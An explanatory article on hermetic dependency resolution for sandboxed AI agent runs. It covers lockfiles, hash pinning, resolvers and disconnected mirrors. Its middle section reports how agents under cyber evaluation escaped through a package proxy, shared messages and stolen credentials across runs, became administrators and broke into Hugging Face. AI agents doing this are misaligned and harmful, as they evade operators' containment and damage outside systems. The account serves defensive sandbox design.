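# Hermetic dependency resolution for sandboxed AI agent runs

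## What is hermetic dependency resolution?

Hermetic dependency resolution supplies software to a computer job that must run without internet access. Before the job starts, its operators specify the exact files for all the outside software it may install, and check those files. The job then installs only from a closed copy of them. The idea comes from how large software companies build their own products. It also suits testing AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task by issuing commands to a computer, reading the output and issuing more.

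An agent under test usually works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent and code inside it can reach. An agent run is one attempt by an agent at one task, inside its own environment. Ordinary programming work depends heavily on other people's code. An agent fixing a bug in a data-analysis program may need a dozen libraries before it can start the program, and those libraries normally come from a public website. Operators who cut off the internet break the task, but leaving a service in place to supply the libraries may open a route to the outside. Egress is any path by which traffic leaves the sandbox, including a path through another service.

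### What an install command does

When an agent runs `pip install` followed by a package name, pip, Python's standard installer, looks the name up in a registry. A package is an archive of code published under a name and version number, and a registry is a service that stores packages and provides them to installers. The default registry is PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Operators can give pip other places to search, but according to pip's documentation, none of them has priority. pip checks them all and takes the best match by version number, so it can install a public package instead of a private one with the same name, a problem called dependency confusion.

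Most packages need other packages, which in turn need others. A transitive dependency is a package that the agent didn't request but that something it requested depends on. Each package states its requirements in a form such as `foo>=1.3`, which means version 1.3 of foo or later. A program called the resolver looks for one version of each package so that all the requirements are met. pip takes the latest version that fits, so the same command can install different code on Monday and Friday if an author releases a new version in between.

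A lockfile prevents this by recording exactly which versions and files the resolver chose. A good lockfile also holds a hash of each file, a short value computed from the file's bytes that changes if the file does. To pin a dependency means to fix it to one version and, in the strict sense, to one file identified by its hash. The strict sense matters because one version of a package can have different files for different operating systems and processors. The source of the hash also matters. PyPI supplies a hash with each download link, and pip uses it to catch damaged downloads, but pip's *Secure installs* warns that a hash from the remote server doesn't usefully protect against tampering. Anyone able to replace the file on that server could also replace its hash.

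Once the versions are settled, pip downloads the files, and their format determines whether third-party code runs at this point. A wheel is a prebuilt package that, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats*, contains exactly the files the installer has to copy into place. A source distribution contains source code, and pip must first build a wheel from it by running a build program that the package specifies. This program may be needed to compile parts written in C, for example, but it can do anything the user's account can do. pip uses the source distribution when it finds no suitable wheel, so an agent can trigger a build without asking for one. Code that runs while a package is being built or installed is called install-time code. It can run even before installation begins, because pip has to run the build program to learn the package's name and version when it is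 given a source distribution directly.

npm long went further. Until its twelfth major version, it ran the install scripts of every dependency by default, transitive ones included, although very few packages need such scripts. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) describes the consequence in the case of axios, a popular JavaScript library: a compromised release brought in a new dependency whose install script planted malware. Two rival installers, pnpm and Bun, already blocked these scripts. npm followed in July 2026 with version 12, which runs them only if the project has explicitly allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The same release stopped npm from following dependencies that point to a Git repository or a web address outside the registry, again unless the project allows it.

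The last step is the import, when a program loads the package and the package's code runs with that program's permissions. Blocking install scripts doesn't prevent this. A wheel that pip copied into place without running any of its code can do at import everything a build program could have done earlier. The import name can also differ from the install name. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* notes that a project called "foo" may provide a package that programs can import only as "bar". An agent that guesses the install name from a program's import line may therefore ask the registry for the wrong package.

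### Hermetic, reproducible and air-gapped

"Hermetic" first described builds, which turn source code into a finished program. Google's *Release Engineering* defines a build as hermetic if it is unaffected by the software installed on the build machine, uses known versions of compilers and libraries, and does not rely on services outside the build environment. When Google's engineers fix a bug in a program they built last month, they rebuild it with last month's compiler. Google released its internal build tool, Blaze, to the public as Bazel. Bazel's documentation describes two parts of hermeticity: isolation from the host machine, and a reliable way (usually a hash) to tell whether the inputs have changed.

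VirtusLab's *Hermeticity*, part of the software company's guide to Bazel, gives the shortest definition: "the recorded inputs are the real inputs". A build that uses whichever compiler it finds on the machine doesn't meet this definition, because nobody recorded that compiler as an input. Even a project that built its whole set of C++ tools inside the build still had to list the host's command shell as an exception, according to VirtusLab. In practice, hermetic systems tend to have some known leaks, and the number of them is a fair measure of a system's quality.

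Hermetic dependency resolution means that the files an agent can install depend only on a list declared beforehand. The same model may still act differently in two runs with identical packages, but a library release between the runs can't be the reason.

People easily confuse hermetic with reproducible and air-gapped. A build is reproducible, according to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result. An air-gapped computer, according to TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, is physically separate from other machines, so people carry data to it on removable media. Many engineers use the term more loosely, for any network with no route to the internet. Google's chapter links hermetic builds to reproducibility by expecting identical results from them, but SLSA, a security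 framework for software supply chains, treats the two properties separately. Under an early draft of SLSA's *Requirements*, a build is hermetic if every step, source and dependency was declared up front, with references that cannot change, and the build steps had no network access. The draft lists identical output as a separate requirement, which is only "best effort" even at the highest level.

Each property can hold without the other two:

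- **Hermetic only.** A developer builds a program on an ordinary online laptop, inside a container without network access, from files that a lockfile lists in full. The compiler stamps the current time into the program, so the output differs at every build. (One could call the clock an undeclared input. VirtusLab treats timestamps and randomness as a separate problem, and the usage here follows that.)
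- **Reproducible only.** Since August 2023 the toolchain of the programming language Go has come out identical to the last bit whatever the operating system, processor or time of the build, as *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports. Anyone can rebuild it on a machine with the network on, which fails SLSA's test for hermetic, and still get the same bytes.
- **Air-gapped only.** A developer unplugs a laptop after months of use and the build still works, because old downloads and a suitable compiler happen to be lying around. On a colleague's unplugged laptop it may fail or yield a different program.

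A sandbox without internet access may look hermetic because, like an unplugged laptop, it still holds packages left over from earlier work. VirtusLab's *Operating Bazel Builds in Air-Gapped Environments* warns that builds on such a machine can succeed offline and so hide missing inputs. If nobody listed the packages in an agent's sandbox, probably nobody checked them either.

### The proxy and the mirror

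Two common kinds of server can supply packages to a sandbox without giving it direct internet access. They look alike from inside the sandbox because each is an address on the internal network that answers install commands. A pull-through proxy is an internal registry that fetches missing packages on request from upstream (the outside registry that supplies its packages) and keeps copies. A disconnected mirror is a read-only copy of chosen packages on a server with no connection to upstream. When a package is missing, the mirror returns an error, while the proxy requests it from the internet, so a command inside the sandbox causes traffic outside it even when the proxy works as intended. If the proxy's software has a flaw, an agent that takes control of the server also gains its internet connection. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI turned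 off internet access for some tasks but let its models install packages through a service of this kind, and that models under evaluation escaped through a flaw in it in July 2026. A mirror's software can also have flaws, but taking over a properly disconnected mirror does not give an agent a route to the internet. The mirror is less convenient because it lacks any packages its operators did not foresee needing.

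### Five stages

A mirror with no upstream can't fetch packages on demand as a proxy does, so someone has to fill it before the run. This preparation has four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Access to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve | The resolver chooses a version of every package the task needs, transitive dependencies included | Yes, on a machine that no agent can reach |
| Pin | Operators download the chosen files and write their versions and hashes into a lockfile | Yes, on the same machine |
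| Scan | Scanning programs and people examine the files for known vulnerabilities and malicious code | Only to update the lists of known problems |
| Copy | Operators load the approved files onto the mirror, which then becomes read-only | No; the files move within the operators' own systems |
| Run | The agent starts work and installs what it needs from the mirror | None |

The internet connection is closed before the agent starts and stays closed while the agent runs.

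Pinning also has to come before scanning, because a scan result holds only for the file that was scanned, and without a hash nobody can show that the sandbox later installed that same file. Operators still have to copy the dependencies even if they have a lockfile, because a lockfile only lists them and, as VirtusLab stresses, does not make them available.

Existing tools support much of this. pip can resolve a set of requirements and report the result without installing anything. Hermeto, a program that fetches dependencies before a build, takes only those the project has explicitly declared, typically in a lockfile, and its developers aim for it never to execute arbitrary code while fetching. Red Hat (2026) describes a working version for the software images behind its AI notebooks, in which lockfiles pin the dependencies, a tool such as Hermeto downloads them before the build, and the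 build installs them from a local cache with no network access. However, Red Hat's build follows fixed instructions and involves no attempt to escape isolation, whereas an agent writes its own instructions as it runs.

For that reason, the block on internet traffic has to sit outside the sandbox. VirtusLab gives the same advice for ordinary builds, because one forgotten setting in the build tool could otherwise reopen a public route. The case is stronger for agents, because an agent that can run the installer can usually change the installer's settings too.

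### Two aims

People adopt these measures for two purposes. One is containment, which means preventing the agent and any code it writes from acting on the world outside the sandbox. The other is protection from malicious packages, which might steal any passwords and keys they can reach, damage the agent's work or falsify the test result. Both involve package installation, but a measure that helps with one may not help with the other.

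A sandbox that installs packages through a pull-through proxy, requires a hash for every file and disables install scripts has decent protection against supply-chain attacks. A file altered after the operators pinned it will fail the hash check, and a malicious install script will not run. But these measures do almost nothing to contain the agent, because it can write any code itself without needing a malicious package, and the proxy is still connected to the internet.

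A disconnected mirror gives the agent no route out through it, but it can still contain malicious packages if its operators filled it without scanning. A malicious package's code will run when the agent imports it, and it can delete files or rewrite the tests that decide whether the agent succeeded. The package may also leave the sandbox after the run, for example if an engineer copies the agent's finished program, with the package included, to a laptop and runs it there.

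Good containment limits the harm a malicious package can do, since a package that steals a password inside a sealed sandbox has nowhere to send it. Clean packages help containment much less. They remove some flawed software that an agent could have exploited, but even if every library is well made and thoroughly scanned, a capable agent can still look for a weakness in the service that delivers the packages.

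## How does a package registry become a way out of a sandbox?

The service that delivers packages to a sandbox is often a registry manager, such as JFrog's Artifactory, a server that companies use to store and distribute the software their teams build with. A registry manager fetches packages from upstream, accepts uploads, keeps a shared cache, issues credentials and runs extensions. It also has separate code for each package format. The version history in JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* covers packages for Python, JavaScript, Rust and Debian Linux, as well as container images, AI models and plugins for AI agents. To install a library, an agent needs only the file for a given name and version, but it can also reach the code for these other features, any of which may contain a flaw.

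### The server in OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through a package service, an internal Artifactory server, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Once on the internet, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, each run had its own container with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the container's network connections from outside the container. The runs in the July incident had no direct internet access and used Artifactory as a pull-through proxy. Some other workloads could also read web pages through a separate caching service.

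The design reduced direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable. OpenAI also wanted to know which model had done what on the network. But many of the runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, which works against that aim because the server's records show them all as a single user.

### Five functions and their risks

Each function of a registry manager has an ordinary use in a company and creates a risk when an agent can reach it.

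| Function | Ordinary use | Risk | Property that removes the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches from upstream | Any public package is available on request | Outbound relay: the server contacts outside addresses for the agent | The server has no network route to the outside |
| Accepts uploads | Teams publish their own packages | Channel between runs: agents leave messages and files for each other | Sandboxes can only read; operators load files by a separate path |
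| Shares a cache | One download serves every user | Substituted package or image: one run changes what another receives | The contents are fixed, and installers check hashes from a lockfile kept elsewhere |
| Issues credentials | Different users get different permissions | Wider privileges: an ordinary user becomes an administrator | Sandboxes can reach no accounts, tokens or administrator functions |
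| Runs extensions | Companies adapt the server to their needs | Wider privileges: the agent's code runs on the server itself | Nobody can add code to the running server |

A firewall around the sandbox detects only permitted traffic to an internal proxy, not the proxy's own requests to outside sites. Administrators normally decide which outside registries the proxy may contact, but in some package formats the index entry for a package also gives a web address that the proxy has to follow. If the proxy checks such addresses carelessly, a client may be able to direct it to a site the client chooses and read the reply. This class of flaw is called server-side request forgery. JFrog published six advisories about it between 27 July and 25 August 2026, five of them for particular kinds of repository, such as those for Rust packages. Exploiting the Rust flaw required only permission to read packages.

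Even a flawless proxy sends some information out, because it has to request packages from upstream by name. The server must therefore have no route to the outside. Turning off fetching in its settings is weaker protection, since an agent that gains administrator rights can turn it back on.

The agents at OpenAI could communicate through the server without exploiting a flaw. According to OpenAI, the shared credential they were given to obtain packages also let them write files. In May, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board where runs that were supposed to be separate shared their discoveries. On 10 July, one agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials it had found on the internet, making them available to agents in later runs. According to JFrog's *Fast Remediation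 Is the New Trust Model* (2026), the upload credential gave the agents a shared memory.

Blocking file uploads may not close this channel completely, because even a few words stored on the server, such as in a name, can form a message. Ordinary record-keeping can also pass on a little information. JFrog notes, for example, that Artifactory keeps a download count and a last download date for container images. Closing the channel completely requires that nothing one run does can change what another run receives.

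Starting on 9 July, an agent in one OpenAI run tried to replace a container image (the packaged files from which a container starts) in Artifactory's cache, and it managed to store its own image under a trusted name. A later run that requested the trusted image could have started the agent's version instead, although OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. On 12 August, JFrog published advisories on two more flaws in Artifactory's cache. Both were high severity, and one could be exploited without logging in.

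Hash checks catch a substituted package only if the lockfile doesn't come from the same server as the package. Operators can similarly protect images by requesting them by hash, because someone can make a name point to a different image.

Caches can also carry secrets from one run to the next. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material for forging administrator credentials, which earlier runs had left in a part of the cache that anyone could read. The agents used it to regain control of the server. Operators can prevent this by starting each run with a fresh copy of the server and deleting it afterwards.

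Artifactory gives its users tokens, signed by the server, that prove who they are and what they may do. On 26 June, agents that had only the shared credential used a flaw in the server's token checks to become administrators. They then installed plugins, which are scripts that extend Artifactory and run with the server's permissions. This let them run commands on the machine that fetched packages from the internet. In September JFrog disabled remote plugin installation by default, but plugins already on a server's disk still work.

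A simple file server with a read-only disk and no network route to the outside can have all five properties. It signs nothing, loads no plugins, and has no higher privileges for users to gain.

### Repairs from April to July

According to OpenAI, agents wrote their first known file to the server on 20 April. By 26 May they had used it to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed some of the message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists both episodes among the warnings OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

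Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity made the server unavailable. The next day responders found an unauthorized user and plugins that could run commands. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the parts of Artifactory it knew to be vulnerable and restricted the types of request agents could make. Early that afternoon the server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, so the repair seemed to work.

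Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached a public website again. Later that day they set up a new message board on the server. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through Artifactory.

OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. Its staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also cut the test environment off from Artifactory and later removed the Artifactory server from that environment.

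### The limits of patching

The July repair fixed the token flaw that had given agents administrator rights, but it didn't contain the agents because the server still had an internet connection and other flaws. OpenAI describes the flaw behind the later escape as separate and previously unknown. Operators can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported, and in this case the agents under test were finding the flaws.

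JFrog draws a more hopeful lesson, arguing that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security and that the same models can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. As evidence, it says OpenAI was running "a fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. JFrog doesn't date that event, but if it means the outage of 4 July, the agents escaped again, this time from the patched system. Whichever event it means, "fully patched" covers only flaws that somebody had already found.

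The speed of a repair is also measured from when the vendor learns of the problem. OpenAI reported the token flaw to JFrog on 6 July, almost six weeks after agents had first reached the internet through the server. JFrog published its advisories three weeks later, on 27 July. That may be quick by industry standards, but an agent that finds a flaw during a run can use it at once.

JFrog fixed 21 more flaws on 12 August, four on 25 August and a critical one on 28 August. In October it fixed several others of high severity, and it is withholding their details while customers upgrade. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites reports that attackers were exploiting the critical flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September. So many flaws were probably found partly because people and models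 were searching hard, and Artifactory may well be safer now than it was in June. But a sandbox operator needs the server to be secure on the day of the run, and can't infer from a long list of recent fixes that no flaws remain.

The OpenAI case was also an extreme test. The model behind most of the activity had been trained to be persistent, during a period when the server already offered a message board and internet access, and it ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its product's standard instructions and software could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure to less than one percent of its earlier level. Many agents may therefore never attack their package server, but containment still has to work for those that do, especially when the test is meant to measure hacking ability.

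According to JFrog, the full chain of events took 3 million hours of computing time on GPUs, the type of chip that runs AI models. A large AI company could manage that, since a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would take twelve and a half days. JFrog doesn't break down the total, so we can't work out how many GPU hours it took to find any single flaw.

### How many vulnerabilities were there?

*Before the Hugging Face Breach* notes that OpenAI first described one unknown vulnerability while JFrog described several, and that neither had confirmed which ones the agents used. JFrog lists nine vulnerabilities as fixed in Artifactory 7.161.15, released on 27 July. It published 13 advisories that day because it also announced four flaws that earlier versions had already fixed.

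Neither figure is a count of the flaws that agents exploited. OpenAI's later report describes several of those, including the token flaw and the one that allowed the image substitution. The token flaw closely matches one of the four extra advisories, and the image flaw was not fixed until 12 August, so the nine fixes leave out at least two of the flaws that agents used.

JFrog warned with the July release that several of the flaws could combine into a critical attack if a server had anonymous access enabled, meaning that people could use it without logging in. JFrog says this setting is off by default and advises against it in production. The advice is sound for a full registry manager, because requiring a login limits who can begin an attack. It protects less against an agent that needs a credential to install packages and can use the same credential to look for flaws. According to JFrog,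 the critical flaw of 28 August could let someone without a login become an administrator even on a server in its default configuration.

Anonymous access is less of a concern on a read-only mirror of public packages, because every run is already allowed to read every file and the server can grant no other permissions. Private packages need more care because not every run should be able to read them.

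JFrog updated its cloud customers' servers, but companies that run their own copy of Artifactory, as OpenAI did, had to install the new version themselves. JFrog acknowledges that self-hosted servers take more effort to monitor and update.

### New rules for connected services

OpenAI now distinguishes direct internet access from transitive access, which passes through another service. Under its new rules, technical controls deny both to high-risk or untrusted workloads. The only exception is a cached internet service for specific tasks that need it. Other research workloads may also use that service, and may have it fetch live pages, but only with case-by-case approval.

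OpenAI is placing one layer of network restrictions at the sandbox and an independent one around the whole cluster of machines. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, and preventing a compromised service from changing its own network limits. It is taking this last measure because on 19 July agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points in OpenAI's cloud, which may have exposed some internal systems to traffic from the internet.

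A ban on transitive access fits the incident much better than more patches would, because it applies no matter which flaw an agent finds. The exception is the weak point, since in May agents had used OpenAI's earlier web cache to send data to Hugging Face and set up a relay there. A cache that holds only pages collected beforehand is similar to a disconnected mirror, but a cache whose server is still connected to the internet has the same basic problem as Artifactory. OpenAI doesn't specify which kind the high-risk workloads will use, and some of the changes were unfinished when it published the report.

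Singapore's communications and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives more conventional advice. Its advisory *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository*, issued before OpenAI's technical report, warns that internal package registries and build caches can serve as "breakout points". IMDA recommends that operators protect them through patching, monitoring and least privilege (giving each user and program only the permissions it needs). It also tells operators to treat evaluation agents as untrusted, isolate their networks and keep durable logs of every command and web request.

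OpenAI patched known flaws, and the agents found others. Its monitoring produced an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the evaluation continued. Such monitoring needs someone with the authority and instructions to stop a run.

Applying least privilege to the server as well as to the agents would have made the biggest difference. A credential that only allowed downloads would have blocked the first message board, but not the flaws that agents found later. The server needed an internet connection only because OpenAI had not chosen the packages in advance.

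## How are dependencies resolved and pinned before the run?

Operators who choose packages in advance start with a short list of the task's direct dependencies and run a resolver on it, using a machine with internet access. The resolver's output has to include every transitive dependency, because the sandbox has no other source for missing packages.

### How a resolver searches

Each requirement rules out some versions of a package, and each remaining version may have its own requirements. Python allows only one version of a package in an environment, so two packages that need different versions of a third cannot work together. npm has fewer of these conflicts because it can install several versions of a package side by side.

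According to Astral's *Resolver internals*, part of the documentation for the Python installer uv, finding versions that meet every requirement is equivalent to Boolean satisfiability (SAT). SAT asks whether each statement in a set can be marked true or false so that a given set of logical rules holds. In dependency resolution, a statement might be "the environment contains C 1.5", and a rule might be "if the environment contains A 1.0, it also contains C 1.4 or C 1.5". SAT is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In the worst case a resolver has to try every combination of versions, and twenty packages with ten versions each have 100 billion billion combinations.

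Real projects are usually much easier to resolve. Neighboring releases of a package tend to have similar requirements, and most of the time the resolver can pick versions one by one without backtracking. According to Astral, the slowest part of resolution in uv is loading package metadata, not the search itself.

uv searches with an algorithm called PubGrub. It takes an undecided package, starting with those that have the strictest requirements, and picks the newest version that fits everything decided so far. It then adds that version's own requirements to the list and moves on to the next package. If no version of some package fits, PubGrub works out which earlier choices caused the conflict, records that they can't go together, and goes back to try another version. The record keeps it from running into the same conflict again. If the conflict goes all the way back to the project's own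 requirements, there is no solution, and uv uses the records to explain why. uv also has a shortcut for two packages that keep conflicting: after five conflicts it changes the order in which it decides them.

pip was slow to get a proper resolver. Up to version 20.2, according to pip's *User Guide*, it simply used the first requirement it found for each package, and could easily install a version that conflicted with what another package needed.

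Even a correct resolver uses only the constraints that package authors have declared. The versions it picks satisfy those constraints, but operators still have to run the task's tests to find out whether they work. For example, if a new release declares that it doesn't support the latest version of Python, a resolver running on that Python may pick an older release without that limit, which is no more likely to work. uv ignores most upper limits on the Python version for this reason.

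### A worked example

Suppose a task needs packages A and B. The only version of A is 1.0, which requires C 1.2 or later, but below 2.0. The only version of B is 3.1, which requires C 1.4 or later. The operators resolve the task's dependencies on 2 March 2026, and C's author publishes version 1.6 on 20 March. On 1 April the operators run the same command again, without a lockfile.

| Date | Versions of C in the registry | Versions that A and B both allow | Version chosen |
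|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 2.0 | 1.4, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 April | 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.6 |

The task is unchanged, but an agent tested in April works with different software from one tested in March. If C 1.6 fixes a bug that made the task hard, the April agent may score higher without being any better.

Suppose that B 3.2 comes out in May and requires C 2.0 or later. A resolver starting afresh picks A 1.0 and then B 3.2, the newest version of each, and finds that no version of C suits both. It records that A 1.0 and B 3.2 are incompatible, returns to B 3.1 and again selects C 1.6. The order of the list can also change the result. If B came first, uv would try to keep B 3.2 by looking for an older A that accepts C 2.0.

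To prevent these changes, the operators save the March result as a lockfile. In the format that pip reads, it looks like this:

```
A==1.0 \
    --hash=sha256:5b1e...
B==3.1 \
    --hash=sha256:c07a...
C==1.5 \
    --hash=sha256:91d4... \
    --hash=sha256:3fe8...
```

The hashes are invented and shortened; a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters. C has two hashes because it contains compiled code, and its author publishes one file for Intel and AMD processors and another for ARM processors.

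### Versions, files and whole sets

The weakest form of pinning specifies only a version. If the operators had pinned only `A==1.0` and `B==3.1`, C could still have changed from 1.5 to 1.6. A version number also doesn't identify a single file. Astral counts 73 different wheels for version 2.3.2 of numpy, a library for numerical work.

Adding a hash to a package's version pin makes an altered copy of the package fail the check, but its dependencies can still change. The strongest form of pinning fixes a version and a hash for every package, including transitive dependencies. An agent run needs this form because a single unpinned package can change the environment.

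pip enforces it in a strict mode, which operators turn on with `--require-hashes`. In this mode pip stops with an error unless all of these hold:

- Every package it would install is in the list, including transitive dependencies.
- Each entry gives one exact version, or a fixed file path or web address.
- Each entry has at least one hash.
- The downloaded file matches one of the hashes.

pip recommends SHA-256 and rejects weaker algorithms such as MD5 and SHA-1. There is one old exception: if the requirement is a web address with an MD5 hash at the end, pip accepts it. Operators should replace any such entries, because people have long known how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash.

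In pip, a single hash anywhere in the list turns on strict mode for every package. pip 26.2 added `--no-require-hashes`, which turns this off so that pip checks only the packages that have hashes. According to uv's source code, its default mode also checks hashes only where they are present. Its strict mode requires hashes and refuses dependencies from Git repositories.

npm keeps versions and hashes in a file called `package-lock.json`. The command `npm ci` installs from that file and fails if it disagrees with the project's stated requirements, whereas `npm install` may update it. The documentation for Deno, another program for running JavaScript, recommends freezing the lockfile in automated builds, so that a new dependency causes an error instead of slipping in unnoticed.

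*Use “pip install” safely* recommends using `--no-deps` and `--only-binary :all:` alongside `--require-hashes`. `--no-deps` limits pip to the listed packages, and `--only-binary :all:` blocks source packages. With all three options, pip doesn't resolve dependencies or run build programs during installation.

These options constrain only those who use them. Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, advises that an agent should install exactly what the lockfile lists and never regenerate the lockfile unless asked. If the task needs a new dependency, he wants the agent to submit the lockfile change for review before continuing. This is sensible advice for a cooperative coding assistant, but an agent under test may ignore it. Operators therefore need to keep the original lockfile outside the sandbox and limit what the mirror contains.

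### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that the file is the same one the operators recorded, but not that it was safe when they recorded it. If they had locked the compromised release of axios, strict mode would have delivered that release to every run and rejected any cleaned-up copy under the same version number.

pip's documentation suggests running strict mode on a list without hashes as a convenient way to start collecting them, because the error messages show the hashes of the files pip has just fetched. Anyone who pastes these into the lockfile records the hashes of whatever files the server sent that day. Strict mode will catch later changes, but a file that was already bad will pass every time.

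Deno can record how the author published each npm package, for example with a long-lived access token or through an automated build linked to the source code. This gives some evidence of where a file came from. If operators enable the `no-downgrade` policy, Deno refuses a new version published by a weaker method than the version in the lockfile. This may block an attacker with a stolen token, but not a careless or malicious author who uses the strongest method.

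### Platforms and source packages

A wheel's file name shows which Python versions and systems it works with. Astral gives the example of a PyTorch wheel that works only with CPython 3.12 on ARM Linux. A wheel for tqdm works with any Python 3 on any system.

Lockfiles made on one machine often fail on another because pip shows hashes only for the package files it prefers on the machine where it runs. An engineer who builds the lockfile on an ARM laptop may get a hash error in a sandbox that runs on Intel processors, even though neither file is faulty. Operators can add the missing hashes with the `pip hash` command, or resolve the dependencies inside a copy of the sandbox's image.

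uv tries to produce one lockfile for all systems. Some packages need different dependencies on different systems, so uv splits the search whenever it meets such a condition and solves each branch separately. For a project that supports both old and new versions of Python, the lockfile may contain two versions of numpy. This is useful for a team with mixed computers, but an evaluation usually runs on one known image. Locking for that image alone leaves far fewer files to scan and copy.

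Source packages cause more trouble because their builds run code at install time, may need a compiler that the sandbox lacks, and can determine the package's dependencies as they run. Astral describes a package that requires version 2 of a library when the operators create the lockfile, but version 3 and a second library during a rebuild on the target machine. The lockfile is then wrong, and the installer either fails or has to fetch unreviewed packages.

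A build also has its own dependencies, such as setuptools, a common Python build tool. pip installs these in a separate temporary environment, where ordinary version limits don't apply. Since version 25.3, pip has accepted a second file, through `--build-constraint`, that limits the versions of build dependencies.

Hashes are also less informative for source packages. If pip has cached a wheel it built from a source package, strict mode checks the hash of the original source, not the wheel. So two machines with different compilers can pass the same check and install different binaries.

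Refusing source packages avoids all of this. When a package has no suitable wheel, operators can build one before the run and put its hash in the lockfile. The build program then runs once, on a machine that no agent uses.

### Resolving as of a date

A resolver given a cut-off date ignores every file uploaded after that moment. In the example, operators who ran the April resolution with a cut-off of noon on 2 March would get C 1.5 again. Cut-off dates are particularly useful for old tasks. If an agent has to fix a bug in a project as it stood in 2022, for example as part of a benchmark, nobody has to find the right version of each library by hand.

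pip gained this feature in version 26.0, on 30 January 2026, as ichard26 (2026), in *What's new in pip 26.0*, announced on behalf of the pip team. The option is `--uploaded-prior-to`. A plain date stands for midnight at the start of that day, and the pull request on GitHub that introduced the option explains that it admits only files from before that moment. `2025-01-01` therefore means 2024 and earlier. The time zone matters as well, because pip reads a plain date in the machine's local time, and two machines may disagree about a file uploaded near midnight. The guide recommends writing the time in UTC. uv's equivalent option is `--exclude-newer` and npm's is `--before`.

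pip's option has a few gaps. It doesn't apply to local files or to packages from a Git repository. It also needs the registry to supply upload times, which PyPI does, and pip stops with an error if they are missing. A simple internal mirror may well not supply them, so the cut-off belongs in the resolve stage, where the operators still have access to PyPI.

For installers without such an option, operators can put a filter in front of the registry. *TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita et al., 2026) used pypi-timemachine, which passes requests on to PyPI and hides anything newer than a chosen date. The installer needs no changes because the filtered registry looks like an old copy of PyPI. The tool is a proxy with an internet connection, so operators should shut it down before an agent starts.

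pip, npm and Deno also accept an age in place of a date, such as "at least three days old", which serves as a waiting period for new releases. An age moves forward every day, so it doesn't make results repeatable.

A cut-off date can't replace a lockfile. If the cut-off is in March and version 1.5 of package C has since been deleted, the resolver will choose 1.4 without warning. The date helps find a suitable set of versions, and the lockfile records them. Old versions also keep their security flaws, which is usually acceptable in a sealed sandbox meant to reproduce the past, but much less so on a machine connected to anything else.

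### What a package lockfile leaves out

A Python or JavaScript lockfile covers packages for that language. A task usually depends on much more.

| Input | Example | How operators can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | The Linux system that the sandbox starts from | Request it by digest and keep a copy |
| System packages | The encryption library libssl, the video tool ffmpeg | Install them while building the image, then store the finished image |
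| Compilers and build tools | gcc, setuptools | Include them in the image, or build all wheels beforehand |
| The installer | uv | Put one version in the image |
| Browser binaries | The copy of Chromium that a web-testing library controls | Download the matching version into the image |
| First-use downloads | Model weights, vocabulary files | Trigger the download beforehand and record the files' hashes |
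| Online services | A website that a test contacts | Run a local substitute |

A container image can be requested by tag or by digest. In `python:3.13-slim`, the tag is `3.13-slim`, a label that the publisher can move to a newer image at any time. A digest is a hash that identifies the image's contents, so requesting it returns that exact image or an error. The image includes system packages, compilers and the installer, so one digest can pin several of the items in the table.

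Pinning an image by digest doesn't keep it available. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) reports that 2,079 of 3,620 images published in 2023 could no longer be downloaded, even with their addresses and digests. People routinely delete old images, so operators need their own copies.

A Dockerfile, the list of commands for building an image, is a poor substitute for the image itself. A command that installs gcc without naming a version can install a different version when the image is rebuilt later. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks from real projects, reports that a project's dependency files often omit the compilers and system libraries it needs. Its builders had an AI agent start from a bare Linux container and install software until the project's tests would run, then turned the successful commands into a Dockerfile.

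A lockfile can pin Playwright, a library for controlling web browsers, but not the browsers themselves. Users download those with a separate command, so they are easy to miss. Each Playwright release expects particular browser versions, so updating the package without the browsers can break the task.

First-use downloads are harder to spot. The transformers library fetches a model's weights when a program first loads that model, and tiktoken, which splits text into the units that language models read, fetches its vocabulary the same way. Both packages install from a mirror without trouble, but the download fails later, when the agent's program calls the function that needs it. This can look like a mistake by the agent. A cached copy can hide the problem in the operators' own trials. Operators also have to pin the revision of any model or dataset they download, since its owner can change it.

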